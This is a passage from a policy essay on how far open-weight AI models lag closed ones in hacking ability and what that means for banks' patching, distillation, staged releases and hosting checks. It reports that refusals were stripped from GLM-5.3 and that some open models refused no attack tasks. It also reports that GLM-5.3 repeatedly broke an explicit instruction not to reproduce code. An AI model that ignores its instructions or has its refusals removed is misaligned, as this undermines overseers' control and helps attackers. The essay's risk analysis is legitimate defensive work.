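Raschka's figure is shorter than Epoch AI's partly because he looked at a newer model. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops suddenly.

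Closed models also made an unusually large jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview and, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, placed the model about seven months ahead of the earlier hacking trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. Open-weight developers had more catching up to do in hacking than in most other work. In May, Epoch AI estimated their overall lag at four months.

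The lag in hacking is not always longer than the lag in general ability. CAISI found that it was shorter for GLM-5.2, released in June, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This gives some reason to suspect that headline lags are too short, since developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or otherwise, and a real bank is more like a private test.

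CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about the same model, perhaps partly because they counted from different dates. Mythos Preview launched roughly six to seven months before Epoch AI published its estimate, and a little under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

The range of four to seven months is more relevant to a threat estimate because it measures hacking. Raschka's figure of three months suggests that the range could shrink, since programming skill also helps with hacking.

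A time lag also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured GLM-5.2 at 51 on a general index, a score that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model was already at 60, and nobody could know in June how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

The faster models improve, the more ability a given lag represents. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a substitute that is L months behind can manage tasks

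2^(−L/D)

times as long as the best model can. AISI's estimate in February was a doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of six and a half months leaves the substitute with tasks 38% as long, and a lag of three months with tasks 64% as long. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research in which the lag and the doubling time were both 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

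### What a head start is worth

Defenders can use the lag to fix their software before attackers get a comparable model without restrictions. If a bank fixes a share r of its remaining flaws each month, the share left after n months is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A bank that fixes 15% of its remaining flaws each month has 38% of them left after six months (0.85⁶). At 30% a month, it has 12% left. Both rates are illustrative.

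Programmers keep adding flaws in the meantime. If the new flaws each month equal a share a of the original number, the share left becomes

a/r + (1 − a/r) × (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses a = 5%, so a bank that starts with 200 flaws acquires ten new ones a month.

| Flaws fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | After 3 months, with new flaws | After 6 months, with new flaws | Level at which the number settles |
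|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 38% | 74% | 58% | 33% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 45% | 26% | 17% |

When new flaws are included, a bank working at the slower rate removes less than half of the total in six months. However long its head start, it would never get below a third of its original number of flaws, because at that point its programmers and suppliers would be adding flaws as fast as it fixed them.

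A bank gains more from fixing flaws faster than from having more time to fix them. The faster bank has fewer flaws left after three months than the slower one has after six, and the difference grows once new flaws appear. If the lag in hacking fell to Raschka's three months, a bank could make up for it by fixing flaws twice as fast.

A bank's head start begins when it gets the model, or patches from a supplier that has the model. The British banks still waiting for Mythos at the end of May had lost nearly two months. If the lag is six months and a bank that relies on the model to find its flaws waits three months for it, the bank has three months left, so the table's three-month columns apply.

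Published security fixes can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached Firefox's users. Open-source projects that publish fixes long before shipping them lose part of their head start over attackers, which they could regain by shipping sooner.

### Cheaper attempts

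A lag measures the time until a substitute can do the same work in one attempt, but attackers with a cheap model can try repeatedly. Kimi K3 took over AISI's practice network one time in ten. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is about the best models' success rate in a single attempt.

Ten attempts can be inexpensive. At the prices AISI used in July, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help an attacker less if the bank detects an early one and blocks the rest, and they don't help at all if the model fails for the same reason every time. Cheap models therefore narrow the gap most at organisations that don't monitor their networks.

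Using a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to a Mozilla report cited in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

Running the best open-weight models privately takes a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* says that Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 requires 64 or more AI chips. On a general index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. An attacker who insists on complete privacy must therefore spend heavily or accept a longer lag, while all others have to go through a hosting company.

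### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than having the model learn the same skills through trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it in their terms of use.

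In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this improperly. It also hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

How much this matters to a bank depends on how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched, which is very little time to collect that model's answers, train on them and publish the result. This is weak evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro did not rely on distilling that model, though answers from earlier models could still have helped.

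If distillation shortens the lag, access controls have a benefit that the formula above leaves out. A developer that withholds its model's most dangerous answers from the public also prevents others from training on them, so V rises more slowly. If this lengthened the lag from six months to eight, a bank that fixes 15% of its remaining flaws each month and gains no new ones would have 27% of its original flaws left when attackers catch up, instead of 38%.

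These controls protect hacking skills better than general skills. A distiller can still use millions of harmless answers to teach a model programming, and a model that programs well is easier to train for hacking. The developer also has to spot the many ordinary-looking accounts that a distiller may use, and closing accounts too readily would shut out honest customers.

### Safeguards in a model that anyone can change

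Removing an open-weight model's trained refusals may reduce its ability only slightly. Anthropic tested a modified version of GLM-5.3 on three sets of harmful requests. On two of them, the modification cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same, according to Kumari. Other people published modified versions within days of the model's launch.

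Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. In the formula, b is close to zero for these models. Better refusals would still deter some novices, at least until they found a modified copy, so developers may as well include them.

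### Testing and staged release

Governments can test a model before its weights come out, even a Chinese company's model, if the company offers hosted access first. The British and American testers did this with Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had no power to stop the release, and four days would have given banks very little time to respond to bad news.

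Such a test is most useful for measuring how far the new model would raise V. A release that adds nothing to what attackers can already download does no extra harm, and delaying it would only hold up defenders. Kimi K3 did raise V, reaching step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time.

Anthropic wants governments to independently test GLM-5.3's successors. It would also benefit commercially from tighter rules on free competitors, so it matters that government testers at CAISI broadly agreed with Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3.

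Z.ai tried a staged release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

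A two-week head start gives a bank time to fix only a small share of its flaws, about 8% if it fixes 15% a month and about 16% if it fixes 30%. Only Z.ai's partners had the model during those two weeks, so most other banks could benefit only if a partner repaired software they use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence, it could no longer give verified users access that others lacked.

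A longer stage would help more. If a developer offered only hosted access for four months, it could run classifiers and close accounts, and honest customers could still use the model for defence. But it would lose some of the users who choose open weights because they want to run the model themselves, and a competitor might publish first. Developers are therefore unlikely to wait that long unless several agree to, or their governments make them.

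Waiting until somebody else has published a comparable model would be a poor rule, because each developer could cite the previous release as proof that its own adds almost nothing, and V would rise a little every few weeks.

### Bans and hosting companies

The bans that the White House hinted at would affect American companies much more than criminals, who can download the same models from another country. They would also take a cheap defensive tool away from small banks. @IT reports that by the end of the same week, 235 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, had signed a letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI joined a day after the letter appeared.

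Checks by hosting companies look more promising, because few attackers can run the largest models themselves. Suppose such checks forced attackers to use a smaller model, reducing V from 25 points to 15. In the original example, restricting the frontier model would then remove 22.5 points of uplift instead of 13.5, without any change by that model's developer.

An attacker can get around hosts' checks by finding one careless host. Almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, and Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* notes that this competition pushes profit margins down. Hosts with thin margins have little money for checks, and strict hosts would lose customers to lax ones. Governments could require basic checks only for the few models that raise V most.

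### What openness gives defenders

Open-weight models can help defenders when closed models refuse. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came under attack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT says that Hugging Face then used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models to defend itself. Trusted access is meant to prevent such refusals, but an organisation in the middle of an attack can't wait two days for a review.

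Banks also have more ordinary reasons to use open-weight models. These models let a bank keep confidential data in-house, and nobody can alter or withdraw them, as AISI points out. A bank that lost Fable 5 overnight in June could have kept working with a weaker, downloaded model.

These benefits depend on whether the bank can run the model safely. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce code from memory. Irregular advises checking how reliably such a model keeps to its limits before giving it more freedom, according to Help Net Security. A bank should start with an isolated copy of its systems and keep the model away from live payments.

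With that precaution, a bank can download GLM-5.3, just as attackers can, and have its own testers measure how far the model gets against the bank's defences. No developer's safety report contains that information. If the model breaks in easily, the bank is in the same position as the old server in the earlier table, and restrictions on better models will do almost nothing to protect it until it fixes the weaknesses the test found.
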